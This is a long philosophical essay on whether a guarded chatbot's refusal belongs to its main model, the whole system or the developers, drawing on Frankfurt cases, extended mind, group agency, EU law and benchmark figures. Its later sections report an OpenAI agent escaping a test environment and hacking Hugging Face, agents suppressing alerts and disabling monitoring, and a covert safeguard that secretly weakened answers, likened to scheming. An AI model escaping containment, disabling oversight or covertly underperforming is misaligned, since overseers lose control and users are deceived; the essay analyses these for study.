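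Applied to a chatbot, this reply leads to a conclusion close to Fischer's verdict on the thug and the gunmen. Levy may be right that a perfect guard affects the model's responsibility for not giving the user the protocol, which is an omission, but wrong about the refusal the model writes.

Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, argue that our reactions are principled. They think Levy has compared answers to different questions, since he asks what Jillian is responsible for *failing* to do but what Connie is responsible for *doing*. To make the cases comparable, they remove Jillian's phobia and add an intervener who would have stopped her from deciding to save the child. Most of us would then say that she isn't responsible for failing to save the child. So we do count disablers when we are asked about an omission.

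Cova and Naar add that the surgeon changes only what Jillian can do on this beach at this moment, not her general capacities. This distinction is close to Whittle's between local and global abilities. Responsibility always requires the capacity to respond to reasons, which Cova and Naar think is a general capacity. Jillian has it even without the surgeon, because if she walked on and robbed an old lady, her phobia would be no excuse. The surgeon therefore can't have given it to her, so her story is no evidence that Black could take it away from Jones.

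Cova and Naar concede, however, that a lifelong intervener may change someone's general capacities, which matters for guards. In one example, Mary can't swim. If her fairy godmother gives her a potion that would let her swim for one hour, and she doesn't drink it, we wouldn't say that she had the power to swim. If the godmother instead gives her a necklace that would let her swim whenever she entered the water, and Mary wears it everywhere for the rest of her life, we might well say that she can swim, even if she never does.

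A production guard that checks every exchange is much more like the necklace than the potion, so it is part of the product's normal circumstances and helps determine the product's general capacities. This isn't true of the weights, because the same weights run inside both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with different guards, and no particular guard is permanent for them.

### Judging Jones without a comparison

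Cova has another reply, which allows that Levy may be right about interveners. He distinguishes two ways of using a Frankfurt case. In the *indirect* argument, we start with an agent whom nobody is monitoring, add the intervener and claim that nothing important has changed. Levy objects to that last step, which the *direct* argument doesn't contain. There, we consider the case with the intervener already in it, judge that the agent is responsible, and conclude that responsibility doesn't require alternatives.

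To test whether people make this judgement directly, Cova gave 200 people a story about a security guard, Mr Jones, who decides to steal a car at the very moment when a device in his brain would otherwise have made him decide to. Of the 179 who agreed that Jones could not have done otherwise, 163 held him responsible. Only 82 said they had compared him with a Jones acting without the intervener. The others held him responsible almost as often (89% against 94%), and the difference was not statistically significant. When they explained their answers, they mostly wrote that he had made a choice or acted on his own.

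In *Countering Cova*, Levy (2014) responded that a direct reaction can still rest on a hidden assumption, in this case that the mind doesn't extend beyond the skull. That is possible, and people's reports of how they reached a verdict are weak evidence against it. But Levy's own argument relies on our reaction to Jillian, and Cova had already pointed out that we can't trust that reaction either if we can't trust our reactions to strange stories about brain chips.

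The direct argument is of little use for language models, because few people have a firm sense of whether a model is responsible for anything. We have to use the indirect argument instead and compare the model with and without its guard. When the output classifier is idle, this comparison shows what produced the refusal, but not whether we should describe the capacities of the main model or those of the product.

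### Where a mind stops

Levy thinks we ignore Black because we assume that a mind and its capacities lie wholly inside the head. Clark and Chalmers attack that assumption in *The Extended Mind*. In the game Tetris, players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees in your head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to see whether it will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. They propose that if part of the world does something we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of the thinking. Philosophers now call this the *parity principle*.

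Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. They say that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as someone with a good memory would have believed it before recalling it.

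The parity principle seems to favour counting the guard as part of the agent. Consider someone who rereads every email before sending it and deletes the angry ones. The rereading is part of how this person decides what to send, even on a day when none of the emails is angry. An output classifier does much the same job from outside the main model's weights. But someone who is sure that an external guard isn't part of the model could conclude that an identical checker wired into the model's own hardware wouldn't be part of it either. The principle requires only that we treat the two checkers alike, so it doesn't settle whether they are part of the agent.

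Clark and Chalmers list four conditions that make Otto's notebook count as part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically accepts what he finds there, and he accepted it once before, when he wrote it down. They aren't sure that the last condition is necessary.

A guard that runs on every exchange is at least as constant as Otto's notebook, which he has to leave behind when he showers, but it meets the other conditions poorly. The main model normally can't look up the guard's verdict while writing, and it has no chance to accept the verdict afterwards because the system acts without consulting it. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs may lie partly in another person's mind, as in an unusually interdependent couple, but they require a high degree of trust, reliance and access. A husband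 who secretly burns his wife's angry letters doesn't become part of her judgement by doing so, and a guard that blocks a model's outputs is in a similar position.

The extended mind thesis is also a poor reason to treat an idle guard as part of the *main model's* mind. Clark and Chalmers are interested in pairs that interact in both directions, with each part actively shaping what happens. Otto wouldn't find the museum without his notebook, but the model's refusal would be exactly the same without an idle output classifier.

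### Useful and safe

The guard and the main model could both belong to something larger, as a salesman and an auditor belong to a company, without the guard being part of the main model's mind. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some organised groups are agents in their own right. Building on his work with Philip Pettit, he says that an agent needs at least three things: states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those representations. A group's view on a question can differ from the majority view of its members, and in extreme cases no member holds it.

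A toy system shows how something like this could happen with a guard. The main model considers only whether an answer would be useful, meaning that it would do what the user wants done. If so, it writes the answer, and if not, it declines. The guard considers only whether the answer would be dangerous, and blocks it if so. Let U mean that the main model judges a full answer useful, D that the guard would judge it dangerous, and A that the user gets it. Then

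A = U ∧ ¬D

or in words, the user gets the answer if it is useful and not dangerous.

| Request | Useful? (main model) | Dangerous? (guard) | Does the user get an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe for yoghurt | Yes | No | Yes |
| A protocol for growing a dangerous virus | Yes | Yes | No |
| The word "and" ten thousand times | No | No | No |
| Instructions for clearing a drain by mixing bleach and ammonia | No | Yes | No |

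On its own, the main model would give out the yoghurt recipe and the virus protocol, and the guard would let through the yoghurt recipe and the ten thousand "ands". The whole system gives out only the yoghurt recipe. If the virus were harmless, the system would also give out the protocol, with no change in the main model's judgement. If the user needed the "ands" to test a printer, the system would give those out, with no change in the guard's judgement. So the system's answers follow the reason "useful and safe", although neither component follows that reason or judges the recipe to be both.

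The guard is idle in the bleach request. Mixing bleach and ammonia gives off toxic gas and doesn't clear drains. The main model declines because the instructions would be useless, so the guard has nothing to block. That reason is enough to explain this refusal, but it doesn't fully explain why the product never gives out such instructions, because the guard would have blocked them even if the mixture had cleared drains perfectly. This is a good reason to count the guard as part of the agent even when it did nothing, and it is consistent with the view that the refusal was the main model's own.

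### A pattern is not yet an agent

A toaster with a fuse heats up only if someone has pushed down the lever and the current is safe. The lever and the fuse each impose one of these conditions independently of the other, and nobody thinks that connecting them makes the toaster an agent with a policy of making toast only when it is wanted and safe.

List's test for group agency excludes the toaster. He thinks we should accept that a group is an agent when we can't explain its behaviour without treating it as one, much as we accept gravity because physics can't do without it. He doesn't count workers on strike as a group agent just because they act together. The toy system also fails the test, because the main model's question, the guard's question and the rule that joins them fully explain its behaviour. A real main model is far harder to describe than the toy one, but that is a reason to treat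 the main model, rather than the whole guarded system, as an agent.

Daniel Dennett's test, which is easier to pass, counts a thing as an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one. We can predict a guarded chatbot's behaviour quite well by assuming that it wants to help, but not with weapons. List regards successful prediction only as evidence of agency, and here the evidence is weak. The same assumption would work equally well for a product whose main model readily writes instructions for making weapons, as long as the guard deletes them all.

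List allows for deep disagreement within a group agent, so the guard doesn't have to share the main model's aims to belong to the same agent, just as an auditor doesn't have to care about sales to belong to a company. The lack of communication between guard and model is a more serious objection. The main model usually receives neither the guard's score nor the basis for it, and an ordinary output classifier has no access to the main model's reasons for its output. Probes and monitors that read a model's reasoning get more information, but it still flows only one way.

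When the US president vetoes a bill, it goes back to Congress with the president's objections, and Congress can write a better one. An output classifier normally blocks a draft without returning it to the main model for revision, so the model may draft the same protocol again the next time someone asks. It may even end an answer by promising further steps that the guard will never let through. List says that a group agent must be reasonably consistent as a whole and revise its beliefs when it learns something new, and a system that keeps drafting and blocking the same text does neither.

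The guard's verdict may also have little to do with danger. Suppose that the toy guard only filters for the words "virus" and "bleach". It would still give the four verdicts in the table, but it would also block a nurse's innocent question about a cold virus and pass a protocol that called the virus "the culture". The system would then be following the reason "useful and free of two words". A classifier trained on many harmful and harmless examples may do better, but a score above a threshold doesn't reveal which features of the text produced it. The matched requests that would test whether the main model responds to reasons should therefore also go to the guard and to the whole system. The system's answers can also change without a change in its reasons. If an engineer lowers the guard's threshold, the system will refuse requests that it previously answered, although no part of it has learned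 anything new about danger.

### What integration would take

For the guarded system to be an agent in List's sense, its parts would have to influence one another's judgements, not just filter one another's output. Suppose a user asks for the story about the laboratory and the main model's draft contains working instructions. The guard returns the draft, rather than deleting it, with a note that the third paragraph gives usable growing conditions. The main model suggests a dropped flask instead, since the plot only needs the technician to make a mistake. The guard approves the change, and the user gets a story without a protocol. The system also keeps a record of the exchange, so when the user later asks for more detail in the third paragraph, the main model doesn't write the instructions again.

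This system would come much closer to List's conditions, because it would have a shared record of how things are and something like a shared goal, and it would revise its plans when one part detected a problem. It would also be harder to explain one component at a time, because each component's verdict would depend on information from the other. Existing guarded systems have these features only in part. Anthropic's sticky routing carries a classifier's verdict over to later messages, but a fallback model that continues Fable's half-written reply receives the text without Fable's reasoning.

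Training could integrate the model and its guard more deeply. Clark and Chalmers point out that people's brains develop in ways that rely on the tools around them. A main model trained together with its guard might similarly learn to leave all questions of danger to the guard, relying on it as Otto relies on his notebook. This would make the guarded system more of a single agent, but it could also make it less safe, because the model would be very dangerous whenever the guard failed. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the layers separate, as OpenAI does with its biology refusals and classifiers.

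Even full integration would not make the system *morally* responsible. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that an organised group can bear responsibility that doesn't reduce to its members' responsibility, but only if the group is a moral agent, which takes more than having goals and acting on them.

Integration would also make the guard less like Black, who plays no part in what happens unless he intervenes. If the main model refuses a request because the guard flagged a similar draft five minutes earlier, the guard has helped cause the refusal, even though it doesn't fire this time. If the main model sends an answer because the guard hasn't flagged it, the absence of a flag is one of the reasons the answer went out. So the view that the whole system refuses is most plausible for systems in which the guard always influences what the main model does, and least plausible for the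 simple output filter that makes the best Frankfurt case.

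## The view that responsibility rests with those who build and run the system

On another view, responsibility rests with the people who build and run the system, because neither the main model nor the whole guarded system can answer for anything. It is therefore a mistake to choose between those two when deciding whose refusal it was, as the earlier views do. If a chatbot gives out a virus protocol, people can sue or fine the company that trained the model, set the classifier's threshold and sold the product, but not the model itself or the classifier that missed the protocol.

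Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, assume that only people and institutions can bear moral or legal responsibility. No legal system treats AI systems as persons, and Porter and colleagues think AI systems aren't moral agents because "they cannot choose not to act as they do". Frankfurt would reject that reason as it stands, since Jones couldn't have done otherwise either. Porter and colleagues would have to say that Jones makes a choice, while an AI system doesn't. They also mention other philosophers' reasons, such as AI systems' lack of consciousness or understanding, which Frankfurt's story doesn't affect.

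The framework covers causal, legal and moral responsibility, as well as the responsibility that comes with having a role, a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. An idle guard doesn't cause the safe outcome, but it still has a role because the developer gave it the task of catching what the model lets through. The guard has this role, but duties and liability belong to the company and the people in it.

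### The responsibility gap

With some machines, it may be unfair to blame even the people who build and run them. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from how we treat ordinary objects. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. He explains this with Fischer and Ravizza's principle that responsibility requires control. An operating manual passes control to the user by specifying what the machine will do.

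This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since it was installed. There is a *responsibility gap* when nobody had enough control over what a machine did to be responsible for it.

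A guarded chatbot only partly fits this description. Its weights normally stay fixed between releases, so the developer can test the same model that users get. But Matthias also points out that nobody can directly read what a neural network has learned, and the developer can't predict every answer. The developer can predict that *some* answers will be dangerous, though, and installing a guard shows that it has done so.

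Guards also affect another of Matthias's examples, a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist. He rejects having an expert check each diagnosis, because the machine is meant for places without experts. An automatic guard can check every answer anywhere, so a chatbot's developer can't use the same excuse for having no check. However, the guard is also trained on examples, and nobody can predict exactly which answers it will miss, so the responsibility gap could reappear in the guard.

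One reply is that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness already cover nearly all supposed gaps in responsibility. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract on blame and AI, attributes this reply to Köhler and colleagues. People are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care, and reckless if they knowingly take an unreasonable risk. A developer who never tested a guard could be negligent about a leaked protocol even if nobody could have predicted the prompt that released it. The reply works well for guards because the danger they are meant to prevent is well known. It doesn't cover a developer who took every reasonable precaution and still had a leak. We could treat that case as Matthias treats a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, where nobody is at fault and society shares the loss.

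Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they threaten anything we should care about. On this account, blame and punishment are valuable mainly because they encourage responsible behaviour and reduce harm, and we can also pursue those goals in other ways. A fine for a leaked protocol could be justified because it would push developers to build better guards, even if no individual deserved blame.

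### Meaningful human control

Developers could also design systems to prevent responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. In the debate about autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners had demanded "meaningful human control" but had no detailed theory of what it meant. The paper builds one from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, turning reasons-responsiveness into *tracking* and ownership of the mechanism into *tracing*.

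A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from Robert Nozick, who thought that people know something only if their belief would follow the truth in other situations too. For a guard, this means roughly that

1. if an answer were dangerous, the guard would flag it, and
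2. if an answer were not dangerous, the guard would not flag it.

Their example of failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It did well on its test photographs, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The toy guard that filters only for the words "virus" and "bleach" has the same fault.

Fischer and Ravizza examine only the process that actually produced an action, which leaves out an idle guard. In their tracking condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the technology as part of the mechanism through which people act, however many layers of software come between those people and the result. To apply that condition, we have to ask what the whole guarded system would do in other circumstances, and the guard helps determine that even when it is idle. The reasons tracked are *human* reasons, so a system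 could meet the condition without having any reasons of its own.

A developer who installs a guard must be able to show that the model and guard together stop dangerous answers and allow harmless ones. A developer who leaves the guard out can still meet the condition if the main model is reliable enough alone, or if the developer controls who uses it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't cope with pedestrians could remain under control if it had its own lane. Releasing an unguarded model only to vetted biologists is a similar solution. A system can meet the condition and still be bad. If a developer removed the guard to sell to poisoners, the system would still track the developer's own bad reasons.

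Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that even after we weigh all the relevant reasons, they may not favour a single option. A guard's threshold is a likely example. A stricter threshold stops more poisoners but also more students, and there may be no single correct balance between the two. Someone at the company then has to choose a threshold and answer for that choice.

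Tracing requires that at least one human involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. It isn't enough for two people to each have half of this understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

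Adding a guard could cause the same failure in an AI company. Suppose the people who train the main model know it sometimes complies with disguised requests, but rely on the guard to catch them. The manager who launches the product accepts responsibility for it, but believes the model would refuse those requests even without a guard. Then nobody both understands the danger and accepts responsibility for it. To meet the tracing condition, the company needs someone who knows how the model behaves by itself and how often the guard fails, and who accepts that a leak would be partly their fault. Without a guard, that person has less to understand, but must be able to defend the decision to rely on the model alone.

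Businesses that build products on someone else's model have a duty too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that operators such as pilots should check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that its designers must not make that check unduly difficult. Anthropic's programming interface makes it harder by returning the same code for refusals and blocks.

According to Kozlovski, the framework deliberately leaves open whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. If it means expert knowledge, probably no large language model is under meaningful human control, with or without a guard.

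### How European law divides model from system

European law places duties on companies, but it distinguishes between the model and the product around it. Under the EU AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system, but it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. The definition given with Recital 100 describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

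The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties that have applied to providers of these models since August 2025. All providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. The Act's *Article 55* requires them to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.

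The duties for a system depend more on its use. The Act bans some harmful practices, requires transparency for chatbots, and makes producers of high-risk systems check before release that the systems comply with the rules. The European Commission explains that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system, so both sets of rules apply.

On a natural reading of these definitions, a trained habit of refusing is part of the model, while a separate classifier is one of the components that turn the model into a system. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would then be one model in two systems. But a company might also use a guard to meet its duty to reduce the *model's* risks, so the legal distinction doesn't clearly assign every guard to either the model or the system.

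According to the European Commission's page on *Recital 114*, the duties for models with systemic risk apply whether a company offers the model alone or inside a product. A developer therefore still has to evaluate a model that it puts behind a guard. Testing only the guarded product would be a poor evaluation, because the guard can hide what the model does.

### California's suit against OpenAI

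On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the absence of safeguards. OpenAI had announced in July that its AI agent had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. He also says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These claims are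 not court findings. Bonta makes them "based on information and belief", which means he believes them to be true from the information he has.

Bonta argues that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition and is a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to stop the practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

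The complaint makes a legal case for the fourth view. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and bases his case on what OpenAI decided, so he can largely ignore the agents' reasons, though he can less easily ignore what the missing safeguards would have done. Boone notes that the complaint also cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. If the agents could have switched off a guard, leaving it out may have made less difference. A developer can also legitimately remove guards during tests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1, but it then needs another way to contain the model.

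### Whom people blame

Judges and juries often rely on common sense about causes, so it matters how ordinary people assign blame when an AI system does harm. *In the loop, out of sync* describes two online experiments about a hospital AI system that decides which patients are most urgent. In every version of the scenario, the system misclassifies a patient, who dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

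The first experiment, with 260 people, varied whether the nurse had to authorise each decision ("in the loop"), intervened only when necessary ("on the loop") or had no control after deployment ("out of the loop"). Ratings for the AI system hardly changed. Ratings for the nurse, the staff and the board were very similar whether the nurse was in or on the loop, but differed significantly when the nurse was out of it. The difference was largest for the nurse, at more than 1.39 standard deviations.

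The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. This had no significant effect on ratings of the AI system or the nurse, but the IT staff and the board received more of the blame when the design was at fault. After allowing for the other factors, the effect accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings for the staff and 3% for the board, although the abstract calls it pronounced.

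*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies of 50 to 160 participants each, using stories in which money disappears from hacked bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100. In the second study, when a user asked an AI system to make money and it chose hacking by itself, the average ratings for causing the losses were 80 for the AI and 51 for the user. When the user ordered the hacking, the AI's rating fell to 62 and the user's rose to 82.

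The fourth study added the developer. In one version, the developer's tests showed that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions, with no significant difference between them. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged.

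In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants gave the tool an average rating of 78 for causing the losses, the language model 69, and the user 25. The user's rating was about half what it had been in the earlier study, where the AI was a single system. So merely describing a product as several components may shift blame away from the person using it.

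Neither set of experiments tests an idle automatic guard. The closest case is a nurse who intervenes only when necessary, but the nurse is a person, and in the story the nurse fails to intervene when needed. All the stories also end in harm, so they offer no evidence about who gets credit when a model refuses and nothing goes wrong.

### What liability leaves open

Even if the company is responsible for everything its chatbot does, we still don't know whether the main model refused the request about the virus because it detected the danger or because it reacted to a word. Similarly, the owner of a muzzled dog is responsible for it whether the dog is gentle or would bite anyone it could reach.

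Kozlovski separates three easily confused kinds of responsibility. *Accountability* means being a proper target of blame or sanctions, and *answerability* means being in a position to explain or justify what happened. *Attributability* concerns whose action it was and what that action reveals about the agent's values. A company can be accountable for a leak and answerable for its guard's threshold, but we can't infer from this what the refusal reveals about the main model.

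The fourth view is therefore compatible with each of the others as an explanation of the refusal. It conflicts with them only if they add that the model or the guarded system is itself morally responsible. A company could be liable for a product whose main model refuses for good reasons, one whose guard masks a dangerous disposition, or one in which only the whole system follows the reason "useful and safe".

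The company also has to consider these differences, not just philosophers. Tracing requires someone to understand what the system can do, and nobody at the company can understand that without knowing what the main model would do when the guard fails.

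## Whether the guard is really separate and really idle

To find out what a main model would do without its guard, we have to know where the model stops and the guard starts. Frankfurt could take this for granted because Black is a different person from Jones and plays no part in what Jones decides. The argument needs both facts. If Black were part of Jones, removing him would leave a different agent, and if he had influenced the decision, he would help explain it. The four views disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether real guards are separate and idle, as Black is.

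### How much of the system made the decision?

Fischer and Ravizza judge an act by holding fixed the mechanism that produced it and varying the reasons. How well the mechanism behind a single refusal responds to reasons can depend on how we describe it. Suppose a user disguises a request for a virus-growing protocol as a request for a story. The main model refuses, and the guard, an output classifier, stays idle. If the mechanism is "the main model processing this prompt", it excludes the guard, and a better disguise might get the protocol written. If the mechanism is "the product handling a request", it includes the guard, which would block the protocol even if the better disguise fooled the main model. Here, including the guard makes the mechanism respond better to reasons, but a crude guard can make it respond worse by blocking a harmless question that the main model would have answered.

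A description can also be too narrow to be useful. "Registering the word 'virus' and refusing" describes a process that can only refuse, because refusing is part of the description. Fischer and Ravizza offer no general formula for choosing a description and rely on our judgement about each case. Philosophers who define knowledge as belief that comes from a reliable process have the same difficulty, which they call the generality problem.

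We mostly agree on where to draw the line around a person, because the skull is an obvious boundary. AI companies draw the line in different places for different purposes. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says that its alignment assessment covers the model itself and not the systems it runs in, but many of the capability scores are for Fable 5 with its guards on. Both choices are sensible as long as readers know which one applies. We have less freedom when explaining why a particular refusal happened, because the description should include everything that helped produce the refusal and nothing else.

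### Four places to draw the boundary

The simplest criterion counts a component as part of the main model if it works through the model's own weights. This includes a trained habit of refusing and excludes an external classifier, which has its own weights. But the criterion fails for *run-time steering*, in which the system adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it generates text, to push it towards or away from some kind of behaviour. Steering changes the model's computation without changing its weights.

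We could instead ask whether the components were trained together, though the answer is a better guide to whether they influenced each other than to whether they are separate. Two tennis players who have practised together for ten years have shaped each other's game and are still two players. With a probe, the influence runs one way, because engineers fit the probe to a finished model that never adjusts to it.

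Two-way flow of information was important for deciding whether a model and its guard form a larger agent, but it is too strict a test of what belongs to the main model. While a language model computes a single token, its early layers pass their results to the later ones and get nothing back, yet everyone still counts the early layers as part of the model.

Removability is a better test of whether a guard is separate. Engineers can remove Fable's classifiers without changing the weights, and Anthropic does this whenever it runs those weights under the name Mythos. Removing a trained refusal takes more training, which produces a different model. Steering is again the problem case, because engineers can switch off a steering vector instantly even though it acts in the middle of the model's processing while it is on.

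A guard is therefore separate from the main model if engineers can remove it without changing the weights and if it also acts only on what the model receives or produces, leaving the processing in between alone. This criterion suits questions about explanation because it picks out the components we can remove while keeping the model's own decision process intact.

| Component | Main model's weights? | Trained with the main model? | Information both ways? | Removable without retraining? | Separate? |
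|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External classifier | No | Usually not | No, it only reads | Yes | Yes |
| Activation probe | No, but it reads what they compute | No, fitted afterwards | No, it only reads | Yes | Yes |
| Run-time steering | Yes, with altered activations | No, fitted afterwards | Depends on what triggers it | Yes | Not while it is acting |
| Fallback model | No | No | Only through the conversation's history | Yes | Yes |
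| Trained refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes, from one token to the next | No | No |

The probe is the entry most open to dispute because it reads the main model's internal state. Reading that state doesn't make the probe part of the model, and whether it counts as separate depends more on what it does when it fires. A probe that stops the output is a separate guard with unusually good information, but one that triggers a steering vector has become part of the model's processing.

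Trained refusal is not separate from the model at all, because it is in the model's own weights, just as the willing addict's craving is part of the addict. It may stay idle until needed, but it can't be a counterfactual intervener like Black in Frankfurt's thought experiment, who is a separate person from the agent he monitors.

### The safeguard inside Fable 5

For about two days in June 2026, Fable 5 had a guard that worked inside the model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, preserves the system card's original wording. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a classifier sent their request to Opus, but only the system card mentioned this guard. When a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, for instance by building the infrastructure to train one, Fable would still answer, but the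 system would make it less effective without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The card listed three possible methods, which fall on different sides of the boundary. Modifying the prompt changes what the model reads, while a steering vector changes how the model processes what it reads. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* adds a small set of extra trained weights, so strictly speaking the reply comes from a slightly different model.

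The last two are the closest a deployed guard has come to Black, who was prepared to tamper with Jones's brain. On the great majority of requests, whatever mechanism detected the forbidden topic only monitored, and Fable answered without intervention. On the rest, the user got a deliberately weakened answer from a system that still called itself Fable.

The essay notes that this closely resembles *scheming*, in which a model seems to help while secretly pursuing its own aim. The difference is that Anthropic was making Fable underperform, so nothing had gone wrong with Fable's alignment. That seems right, and it counts against using weights to mark the boundary, because an evaluator who considered only the weights would attribute a sabotaged answer to Fable's character.

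AI researchers were furious within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who found the policy "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called it "secret sabotage". By the next day, Anthropic had told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, later listed the covert safeguard among a few choices that seemed peculiar to Anthropic. It found many of the card's other faults across the industry.

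In the statement that Willison posted, Anthropic says it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust before release, while an invisible one can be aimed more narrowly and cause fewer false alarms. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that automated jailbreaks work by trying many prompts and keeping the ones that don't trigger a flag, which is harder when the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer. But the essay also raises the question of why Anthropic didn't then hide its cybersecurity guards, where a jailbreak seems more dangerous. Hiding a safeguard also keeps users from reporting its false alarms, because they never see them.

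The replacement was ordinary visible fallback. In the system card's changelog for 11 June, Anthropic records that it deleted a footnote about the alignment properties of models under the earlier safeguard, and a word that had suggested this safeguard was different in nature from the rest. Switching to fallback moved the guard from inside the model's processing to outside it, but caused more false alarms. One person commented under the essay that Opus had taken over while they were checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and that its work was good enough that they wouldn't have noticed without the label.

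According to the system card's chapter on model welfare, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard made deployed copies of Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in their reasoning, which led to what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The company then tracked signs of distress in the model's behaviour and activations, and found no more of them with the safeguard it launched than with no safeguard.

Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it resolved the central ones before launch. The model prefers the visible fallback to the hidden version but still has some concerns about the visible one. In the essay, Fable likewise calls silent degradation more uncomfortable than refusal, but the articles it had just read about the controversy probably influenced its answer. These statements are weak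 evidence about what, if anything, the model feels, and Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against its internal states.

Whatever we think about machine feelings, the reasoning failures show that the prototypes were interfering with the process that produces the model's answers. A filter that only reads finished text couldn't have disrupted the model's reasoning partway through.

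### Whose score is 84.3%?

Visible fallback makes clear which model wrote which text, but one model's benchmark score can still include another model's work. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. On Anthropic's runs, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Mythos and Fable have the same weights, but in 20.9% of Fable's trials a classifier fired and Opus did the rest of the task.

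It is odd that Fable's score is closer to Opus's than to Mythos's, given that Opus took part in only a fifth of the trials. If the classifiers had fired at random, and Opus had then done as well as it usually does, we would expect

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

which is 2.6 points above the actual score. We can also work backwards. Assume that the guard made no difference to the trials in which it stayed idle. The whole shortfall of 3.7 points must then come from the trials with fallback, and in those Fable did worse than Mythos would have by

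3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 17.7 points

Over the full test, Opus is only 5.3 points behind Mythos. Perhaps the classifiers tend to fire on the tasks where Opus is furthest behind, or perhaps Opus does worse when it takes over a half-finished job than when it starts from scratch. The difference could also be due to chance. Anthropic ran Mythos and Opus five times on each task, for 445 trials each. If it did the same for Fable and we treat the trials as independent, the 3.7-point gap has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the estimate of 17.7 could easily be off by 11 points or more.

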